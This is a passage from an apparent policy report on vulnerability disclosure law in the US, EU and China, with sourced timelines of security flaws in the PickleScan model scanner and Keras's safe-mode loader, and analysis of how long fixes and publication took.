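Congress has kept the cyber information-sharing law going through temporary spending bills since it first expired at the end of September 2025. The law was due to lapse again on 30 September 2026, until another such bill moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In early November, banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend the law's protections until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing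 law through defense authorization*).

Members of both parties support a long renewal of the protections. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it and insists that Congress also restrict government pressure on social media companies. Senator Gary Peters has proposed a ten-year extension, and a second version of it would also cover the period in 2025 when the protections lapsed.

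The uncertainty seems to have had a limited effect so far. Daniel told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much, although some organisations may have delayed starting. Wiley advises companies to check whether the 2015 law covers what they plan to do with Gold Eagle and, if not, whether a contract could protect them. The law matters little to a researcher who writes privately to PickleScan's maintainers, but much more to a cloud company that tells the government about an unfixed flaw in its own model-serving product.

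### The July 2026 guidance

On 15 July 2026, the day after Gold Eagle's launch, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published their joint guide to disclosure programmes. They advise software companies to publish a policy that tells researchers what they may test and how to report a flaw. They also say companies should accept reports from the public regardless of nationality or age, and should not use non-disclosure agreements to prevent publication.

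The guide does not recommend a particular disclosure window. A company can set a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation. It should then release its fix within the stated time, even if no regular update is due. The agencies warn that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk and that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak.

They also recommend a CVE for every vulnerability in a company's products, including those its own staff find. This would help users, but AI can produce so many findings that some companies are moving away from one CVE per vulnerability. *Policy Pulse* reports that Cisco now groups related bugs of the same type under one CVE and gives the group the score of its most severe bug. For a scanner with 50 missing names, one identifier would be easier for users to follow, as long as the advisory states which version fixes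 all of them.

Another recommendation concerns "safe harbor", a promise that the company will not take legal action against researchers who follow its policy in good faith. This matters little to someone who tests PickleScan on their own computer, but more to someone who uploads harmful test files to a model hub, as Pradhan and colleagues did, because the hub's owner could regard the upload as an attack.

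The promise binds only the company that makes it. *Policy Pulse* describes the guide as soft law because it does not change the laws under which prosecutors could charge researchers. Britain has been considering a legal defence for good-faith research, but the reported version would protect only British nationals with a particular accreditation. *Policy Pulse* puts their number at about 300 of the country's 69,600 cybersecurity professionals.

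Moussouris criticises the guide for omitting ISO/IEC 30111, the international standard on how a company investigates and repairs flaws internally. Moussouris co-wrote that standard and sells advice on the subject, but the objection is reasonable because a company can publish a well-written policy and a contact address without assigning anyone to act on the reports it receives.

### The EU's reporting duty

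The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of hardware and software products. Most of it applies from December 2027, but its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) requires manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products once they become aware of it. They must also report severe security incidents that affect those products.

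A flaw is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration does not meet this test. A flaw that the manufacturer finds and fixes before anyone exploits it does not meet it either, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

The manufacturer reports in three steps, which the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out:

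- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available

The early warning can be short. In it, the manufacturer mainly tells the authorities that attackers are using a flaw and in which EU countries it has made the product available. The 72-hour notification adds the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what the manufacturer and users can do about it. The final report covers severity, impact, details of the fix and any information about the attacker. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

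Manufacturers submit each report once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report reaches ENISA and a national incident-response team at the same time. *Policy Pulse* noted before the start date that the platform would open without an interface for automatic submissions, so staff would have to fill in a web form within the 24-hour deadline.

The reporting duty covers products that a manufacturer sold before the rest of the law applies, as the law firm Freshfields explains. It also continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to the Commission guidance that Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* describes. Manufacturers do not have to search their old products for exploited flaws, but a customer's complaint or a news report can start the reporting period.

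A volunteer who gives away a scanner and earns nothing from it is generally not a manufacturer and has no duty to report. A company that sells a product containing that scanner does have that duty, even if the flaw is in the volunteer's code, because the article covers vulnerabilities contained in the product.

The law has a separate category for open-source stewards, which are organisations such as foundations that provide lasting support for software intended for commercial use. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), stewards must report only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. The law also exempts them from fines. The PyTorch Foundation could fall into this category, in which case its duty to report would depend on how much it helps develop a particular tool, not only on whether it hosts the project.

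It is harder to decide what companies that sell model scanners should report. Suppose a malicious model passes a paid scanner and takes over a customer's computer. If the scanner misread the file, attackers have exploited a flaw in the product, and the company should report it. If the scanner's blocklist merely lacked an entry, the company could argue that the product worked as designed. Reporting every such miss could produce a constant stream of notices. Scanner companies should decide in advance which misses to report, because the 24-hour deadline leaves little time to debate it.

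### China's two-day rule

China's *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* took effect on 1 September 2021. As issued that year, they require a company that provides network products, including software, in China to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. People often call this the 48-hour rule. The report must describe the affected versions, the flaw's technical characteristics and its possible effects.

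The reporting duty applies even if no one has used the flaw in an attack. The ministry can therefore receive details of a flaw that only the finder and the company know about, well before a patch exists. The rules encourage independent researchers to report to the ministry but do not require it.

The rules also restrict what researchers can publish. Researchers may not release information about a flaw before the company offers a remedy, unless they first consult the company and report to the industry and public security ministries, which assess the case. When they publish details of a flaw, they must include the remedy or precautions. They must not exaggerate the danger or publish tools made specifically to exploit a flaw. During major national events, they need the public security ministry's consent to publish. They may not give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or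 individuals other than the product's provider.

A researcher in China can therefore tell a foreign company about a flaw in its product, but might break the rules by telling CERT/CC or a foreign scanner project with the same weakness. This makes shared flaws especially hard to report. If the researcher found the same parsing error in both PickleScan and ModelScan, the safest course would be to send each provider a separate report about its own tool.

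Fixed deadlines such as Project Zero's are also hard to reconcile with these rules. A researcher in China who wants to publish on day 90, before a fix is available, needs the company and the authorities to take part, which removes most of the pressure a deadline is meant to create.

The Log4Shell case was an early test of the system. In November 2021, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported the flaw, which was in a widely used open-source Java library, to the Apache Software Foundation. The engineer followed normal disclosure practice by first telling the people who could fix the code. The ministry later suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

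### One exploited flaw in three markets

Suppose a company sells a model-serving product in the United States, the EU and China. At 9:00 on 1 March 2027, a customer gives the company reliable evidence that attackers used a flaw in the product to run their own code on the customer's server. The company releases a fix on 10 March.

| Time | Step | Required by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Ask CISA for help and nominate the flaw for its catalogue | Nobody, voluntary |
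| 2 March, 9:00 | Send an early warning through ENISA's platform | EU |
| 3 March | Report technical details to the industry ministry | China |
| 4 March, 9:00 | Send a fuller notification through ENISA's platform | EU |
| 24 March | Send a final report, 14 days after the fix | EU |

The Chinese ministry would receive technical details before the EU's fuller notification was due, and both the ministry and the EU would know about the flaw a week before the fix. If the company has a workaround, it should therefore give it to all its customers by 2 March. If it waited until 10 March to warn them, customers would know less than the authorities and the attackers.

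If the flaw is in an open-source package such as vLLM, the company should also tell the package's maintainers on the first day. They may have no legal duty to report the flaw, but they can fix the code for everyone else. China's rules likewise require providers to notify the supplier of an affected component immediately.

The company also has to decide which office sends each report. If staff in China discover the flaw, the limit on giving undisclosed information to foreign organisations could complicate their reporting it to the EU. They can inform the parent company if it is the product's provider, and the parent can then report it in Europe. The company should settle this with lawyers before an attack, since it will have only a day afterwards.

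Without the attack, neither EU deadline would apply and reporting to CISA would remain optional, but the company would still have to report the flaw to China within two days of learning about it.

### Leaks and use for attack

Each of these channels collects reports of flaws that users cannot yet fix. Moussouris asks why an attacker would break into a thousand organisations when one clearinghouse holds the same information. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* raises the same concern about the EU's platform, describing it as both a strong defensive tool and "an extraordinary target".

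When Gold Eagle launched, the officials responsible for it said they were still building a way to distribute information about flaws without leaks. Luta Security points out that CISA's access keys for Amazon's cloud service sat in a public code repository for six months. That incident did not involve vulnerability reports, but it is a reason to ask how Gold Eagle controls access before sending it anything dangerous.

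The EU handles the risk of leaks better because it requires less information. Its reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers already know about, and the early warning need not explain how the attack works. A leak could still tell other attackers which product to examine. National authorities normally pass a report on to their counterparts in other affected EU countries, but the delegated act lets them delay this for security reasons. A delay keeps the most sensitive reports among fewer people, but it also means the other countries are warned later.

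A government could also use a reported flaw to attack others. This concern is strongest for China, where companies must report flaws that might not be known to anyone else. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso argued in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that reports to the industry ministry also reach the Ministry of State Security, which conducts foreign espionage. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had contributed to Chinese state hackers' greater use of previously unknown flaws. The security ministry's reported access and the timing of the increase make this plausible, but they do not show that a particular report led to an attack.

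The exemption from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the US government's main response to the same concern. It should cover Gold Eagle reports that become VINCE cases, because these enter CISA's disclosure programme. Under the executive order, the clearinghouse is also meant to find flaws itself, and it is less clear whether the exemption covers those. The NSA, which helped set up the clearinghouse, gathers foreign intelligence as well as defending US systems. The order does not mention the equities process. A public statement that every flaw in Gold Eagle will go to the maintainer would remove much of the doubt.

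Finders can reduce the damage from a leak or misuse by limiting what they send. For a scanner gap, a coordinator can usually start with the tool's name, the affected versions and a general description. The finder should send the test file directly to the maintainers and give it to a coordinator only if someone there needs it to confirm the flaw. A company with a legal duty to report has less choice, but it can send only what the law requires at each stage and keep working attack code out of the first report.

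## How long disclosures of scanner and loader flaws took

Few public records show how long a disclosure took. A CVE record gives the dates when an authority reserved and published the identifier, but it usually omits the date when the maintainers received the private report. Only two of the 13 entries below have enough dates to measure both the time to a fix and the time to publication. One covers three gaps JFrog found in PickleScan. The other comes from HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025). Keras is a library for building neural networks, and its loader has a "safe mode" that should stop a model file from running harmful code.

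| Flaw | Reported | Acknowledged | Fixed | Published | Days to fix | Days to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan, three gaps (JFrog) | 29 June 2025 | Missing | 2 September 2025 | 2 December 2025 | 65 | 156 |
| Keras, CVE-2025-49655 (HiddenLayer) | 30 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 13 August 2025 | 17 October 2025 | 14 | 79 |
| PickleScan, four gaps (Sonatype) | Missing | Missing | Version 0.0.23, date missing | From 26 February 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
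| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | Missing | Missing | 4 March 2025 | 11 March 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Keras, CVE-2025-8747 | Missing | Missing | By 11 August 2025 | 12 March 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Keras, CVE-2025-9906 | Missing | Missing | By 11 August 2025 | By 19 September 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | Missing | Missing | By 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
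| PickleScan, CVE-2025-71339 | Missing | Missing | Version 0.0.33, date missing | 30 December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Keras, CVE-2026-1462 | Missing | Missing | By 13 April 2026 | 13 April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| PickleScan, CVE-2026-53874 | Missing | Missing | Version 1.0.1, date missing | By 17 June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| PickleScan, PYSEC-2026-456 | Missing | Missing | Version 1.0.4, date missing | By 29 June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
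| Keras, CVE-2026-12481 | Missing | Missing | By 3 July 2026 | 3 July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Keras, CVE-2026-12484 | Missing | Missing | Missing | 19 July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

The "published" column gives the date of the finder's own account or, if there is none, the earliest known date of an advisory or CVE.

### One flaw, several publication dates

A flaw's advisory and its CVE can be published months apart. According to the Vulners database entry *CVE-2025-71339*, the advisory for one PickleScan gap came out on 30 December 2025. The gap didn't receive its CVE until 22 June 2026, 174 days later. Measuring that disclosure from CVE records alone would make it look almost six months slower than it was.

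Some database dates are poor evidence of when a flaw was disclosed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-368* (2026) gives the Keras flaw in HiddenLayer's article a publication date of 29 June 2026, more than eight months after the article appeared. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456* (2026), on a PickleScan gap with the maximum severity score of 10, has a time stamp about eight seconds later. Both dates probably come from a bulk import, so the public may have learned of the PickleScan gap much earlier.

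Databases may also list one flaw twice. PT Security's *PT-2026-50468* (2026) dates a PickleScan gap to 17 June 2026, but its description resembles an advisory Sonatype (2026) lists under 3 February.

### Where the time went

In both of the complete cases, more time passed after the fix than before it.

| Stage | JFrog's PickleScan gaps | HiddenLayer's Keras flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Report to fix | 65 days | 14 days |
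| Fix to publication | 91 days | 65 days |
| Total | 156 days | 79 days |

The Keras maintainers acknowledged HiddenLayer's report in two days and published a fix 12 days later, on 13 August. HiddenLayer's timeline does not make clear whether that is the date of the code change or of version 3.11.3, the first corrected release. If the release came later, users waited more than 14 days for a corrected version they could install.

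HiddenLayer asked about a joint publication on the day of the fix. The maintainers took 12 days to agree to a CVE, and after another 31 days they still had not replied about publishing jointly. HiddenLayer then took 22 more days to publish. The maintainers caused part of this delay by not answering, but HiddenLayer could have warned users without their answer because a fix already existed.

As far as the public account shows, PickleScan's maintainers took 65 days to fix what JFrog reported, and JFrog then waited another 91 days to disclose it. JFrog gives no reason for its wait. During the 65 days, the maintainers released version 0.0.27 on 10 August, which fixed the parsing flaw shared with ModelScan, and version 0.0.30 on 26 August, so they may have been busy with other work before they got to JFrog's report.

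Anthropic and Trail of Bits normally publish full details 30 days after a patch. On that schedule, JFrog's article would have appeared on 2 October, 61 days earlier than it did, and HiddenLayer's on 12 September, 35 days earlier. A shorter deadline for maintainers would not have prevented these delays unless the finders also had to publish on time.

### PickleScan's repeated fixes

Before JFrog's report, Sonatype had found four other gaps in PickleScan. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes the maintainer's response as prompt and says version 0.0.23 fixes all four, but gives no report or release dates. Vulners dates the CVEs for two of them to 26 February and 3 March 2025, but those dates don't show how long the fix took. This case therefore cannot confirm that PickleScan's maintainers usually work faster than they did for JFrog.

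Of the four gaps Sonatype found in PickleScan, one was a name missing from the blocklist and three were in how the tool finds and reads files. After the maintainers fixed those file-handling mistakes, JFrog found three more gaps within months, two of them of the same general kind.

The gap with a severity score of 10 affected every PickleScan version before 1.0.4. It let attackers bypass the whole blocklist, not just one entry. The advisory suggests adding the missing names immediately, then either treating unknown imports as dangerous or switching to an allowlist. Version 1.0.4 closed the reported gap, but its release does not show that the maintainers adopted either of the later changes.

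### How later Keras flaws got round earlier fixes

The history of Keras's safe mode shows the same problem in a loader. Much of that history comes from *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Politecnico di Milano that found several of the flaws.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Someone reports an unsafe way of loading weights through Huntr, which appears to reject the report |
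| January 2025 | Keras's developers fix that problem without an advisory or a CVE |
| 4 March 2025 | Version 3.9 fixes CVE-2025-1550 |
| 12 March 2025 | JFrog publishes a way round the fix, later CVE-2025-8747 |
| By 11 August 2025 | Version 3.11.0 fixes CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 |
| 13 August 2025 | The maintainers publish a fix for HiddenLayer's flaw, which affects versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 |
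| 19 September 2025 | Google publishes CVE-2025-9905, which version 3.11.3 fixes |
| 13 April 2026 | Huntr publishes CVE-2026-1462, another way round safe mode |
| 3 July 2026 | Huntr publishes CVE-2026-12481, which version 3.15.0 appears to fix |
| 19 July 2026 | INCIBE lists CVE-2026-12484, a flaw in version 3.15.0 |

CVE-2025-1550 was the first CVE against safe mode. The developers responded by restricting model files mostly to Keras's own code. Eight days after the fix was released, JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) called it partial and demonstrated a remaining weakness. GitLab's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025) also describes this weakness as a bypass of the fix.

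JFrog says that it and another researcher, Peng Zhou, had independently disclosed the problem to Keras, but it gives no dates, so readers can't judge whether the maintainers had a reasonable time to respond. The Milan team also reported the problem independently, so at least three parties found much the same weakness. That fits the concern about rediscovery, although one case can't show how often it happens. In its article, JFrog warned users not to rely on version 3.9, but it also showed attackers what still worked.

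Official records make this period look shorter. MITRE's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025), from the organisation that maintains the CVE database, gives 14 June 2025 as the date the flaw became public, but links to JFrog's article of 12 March. The flaw was public without a complete fix for at most 58 days if counted from 14 June to the CVE's publication on 11 August, or at most 152 days if counted from JFrog's article. The actual period was shorter if version 3.11.0 came out before 11 August.

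Sources also disagree about which version of Keras fixed the first flaw. MITRE's record, *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* (2025), lists versions before 3.8.0 as affected, whereas Digregorio and colleagues say the fix came in version 3.9. A company using version 3.8 could therefore check MITRE's record and wrongly conclude that it was protected.

Digregorio and colleagues found a second way to use Keras's own code to bypass safe mode (CVE-2025-9906). According to GitLab, version 3.11.0 fixed it with the same code change that fixed CVE-2025-8747. But HiddenLayer's flaw first appears in 3.11.0, so people who updated promptly to fix both flaws installed a release with another one.

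The Milan team next reported that safe mode did not apply to an older Keras file format and that the loader did not warn users of this. Google's open-source security team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", saying it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary. It added that the Keras team might disagree and suggested contacting them directly. The Keras team accepted the report and fixed the problem in version 3.11.3. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025) shows that Google itself then issued the CVE. Researchers who receive a refusal should therefore check whether it comes from the people who maintain the code.

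The pattern recurred in July 2026. MITRE's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in keras-team/keras* (2026) described a flaw in which one part of Keras continued when a safety setting was missing. The security company Corgea compared the source code and concluded that version 3.15.0 was the first clearly fixed release. Sixteen days later, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026) described the same kind of mistake in version 3.15.0, this time in the component that HiddenLayer had reported a year earlier.

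### When to count a flaw as fixed

On 4 March 2025, Keras blocked the attack reported in CVE-2025-1550, which fixed the flaw in the narrowest sense. But users care about whether safe mode stops harmful models, and researchers were still finding ways round it 16 months later. A table of individual CVEs can therefore show a series of quick fixes even though safe mode as a whole never became reliable.

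Deadlines that depend on a fix are hard to apply when the fix is incomplete. If Anthropic's or Trail of Bits' rule had applied, the 30-day wait before publishing full details would have started on 4 March, although JFrog showed on 12 March that the fix was incomplete. Under its new rule, Project Zero avoids this problem by publishing on a set day. The Zero Day Initiative instead sets a new, shorter deadline each time someone bypasses a faulty patch.

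Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible". If a fix had to make the whole protection work, CVE-2025-1550 might never count as fixed, and its finders might never publish. The narrow measure is therefore better for a deadline, but the advisory should tell users that the update closes one route and that they still shouldn't open untrusted models, even in safe mode.

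Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Forty-four worried that a model could run harmful code with safe mode off, but only eight worried about this with it on. The researchers recruited this small sample through social media and professional contacts, so it does not represent all developers. The results still suggest that the name "safe mode" reassures people more than the mode's record justifies.

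### The cases against 90-, 60- and 30-day limits

| Case | Fixed within 90 days? | Within 60 days? | Within 30 days? | Publication and the finder's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan (JFrog) | Yes, 25 days early | No, 5 days late | No, 35 days late | No deadline stated |
| Keras (HiddenLayer) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 19 days past the normal 60 |
| Keras, CVE-2025-8747 (JFrog) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Published before a full fix, no deadline stated |
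| The other ten entries | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

HiddenLayer's policy is undated, so it may not have applied in 2025. If it did, its 60-day period ended on 28 September at the latest, because the period can start before the report. The policy allows a 30-day extension, which would cover the publication date, but HiddenLayer's timeline does not mention one.

A 30-day limit would have helped users in one of the two complete cases and put them at risk in the other. HiddenLayer would have published on 29 August, 16 days after the fix became public, warning users 49 days sooner. JFrog would have published on 29 July, before there was a fix. Even with Anthropic's 14-day extension, the details would have come out on 12 August, three weeks before the fix. Two of the gaps JFrog reported involved misread files, so there was a fairly strong case for keeping the details private until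 the fix.

The maintainers might have worked faster if JFrog had set a 30-day deadline. They were already releasing new versions every few weeks, and a deadline could have led them to prioritize the gaps JFrog reported. It could also have delayed the parsing fix of 10 August.

Most of the other entries show only that a fix existed by the time of publication. Lutra Security's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026) gives a reservation date of 27 January for CVE-2026-1462, 76 days before publication. Huntr normally published 90 days after receiving a report, which would put this report at about 13 January. That is plausible, but Huntr could have granted extra time or published early. CVE-2026-12481 was published only 16 days after it was reserved, but the maintainers may have known about the flaw long before either date.

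### How long users stayed exposed

A timely fix in Keras does not protect someone who keeps an old version. According to pepy.tech's *keras*, in mid-2026 version 3.10.0 accounted for 26.0% of the latest quarter's Keras downloads, and the much newer version 3.15.1 for 22.9%. Version 3.10.0 lacks the fixes for CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9906 and CVE-2025-9905. The counts include automated software tests, which may download the same version thousands of times, so they do not measure the share of users who are exposed. But they show that many systems still install a release with flaws that became public in 2025.

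Companies that include Keras in their products may also start fixing flaws late. MITRE's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) contains a timeline from Red Hat, which includes Keras in its OpenShift AI platform. Red Hat recorded the flaw seven minutes after it became public on 13 April 2026 and later released updates for two versions of the platform. Its customers began waiting for a fix on the day of publication, even though the Keras team had already finished its own fix.

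A hub's scanners could protect people in the meantime, but they can also lag behind. Several weeks after the CVEs became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded test files to Hugging Face with its permission. Protect AI's scanner recognised the file for CVE-2025-1550, but JFrog's found no issue. The team also tested two flaws in Skops, a library for saving models that Hugging Face introduced. No scanner flagged either file, and Hugging Face labelled both "Safe". Finders who report a loader flaw should therefore tell scanner maintainers before publication, so they have time to add a check.

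### Why these cases may not be typical

Two complete timelines are too few to estimate how often maintainers meet a deadline. Both fixes arrived within 90 days, but even with two randomly chosen cases, that would happen about 5% of the time if only 22% of all fixes were that quick (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05).

These disclosures are not a random sample. JFrog and HiddenLayer sell model scanners and chose which findings to publicise, and Sonatype also sells security products. Their dates may be accurate, but a serious flaw in a popular free tool makes better publicity than a minor one or a report that the maintainer rejected. A company may also be more willing to publish a full timeline when the disclosure went well.

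Academic researchers have less commercial interest in their findings, but Digregorio and colleagues do not give report dates, so their cases do not help show how long disclosures took. They also focused on tools that advertised security features, which may have led to more disputes about what counts as a flaw.

The missing cases probably make maintainers look faster than they are. An unanswered report has no fix date, and a weakness that was found but never reported has no dates at all. The problem that Keras's developers quietly fixed in January 2025 is known only because the Milan team searched the project's code history. Measured from the Huntr report of February 2024, that fix would have taken about 11 months, much longer than any limit tested here.
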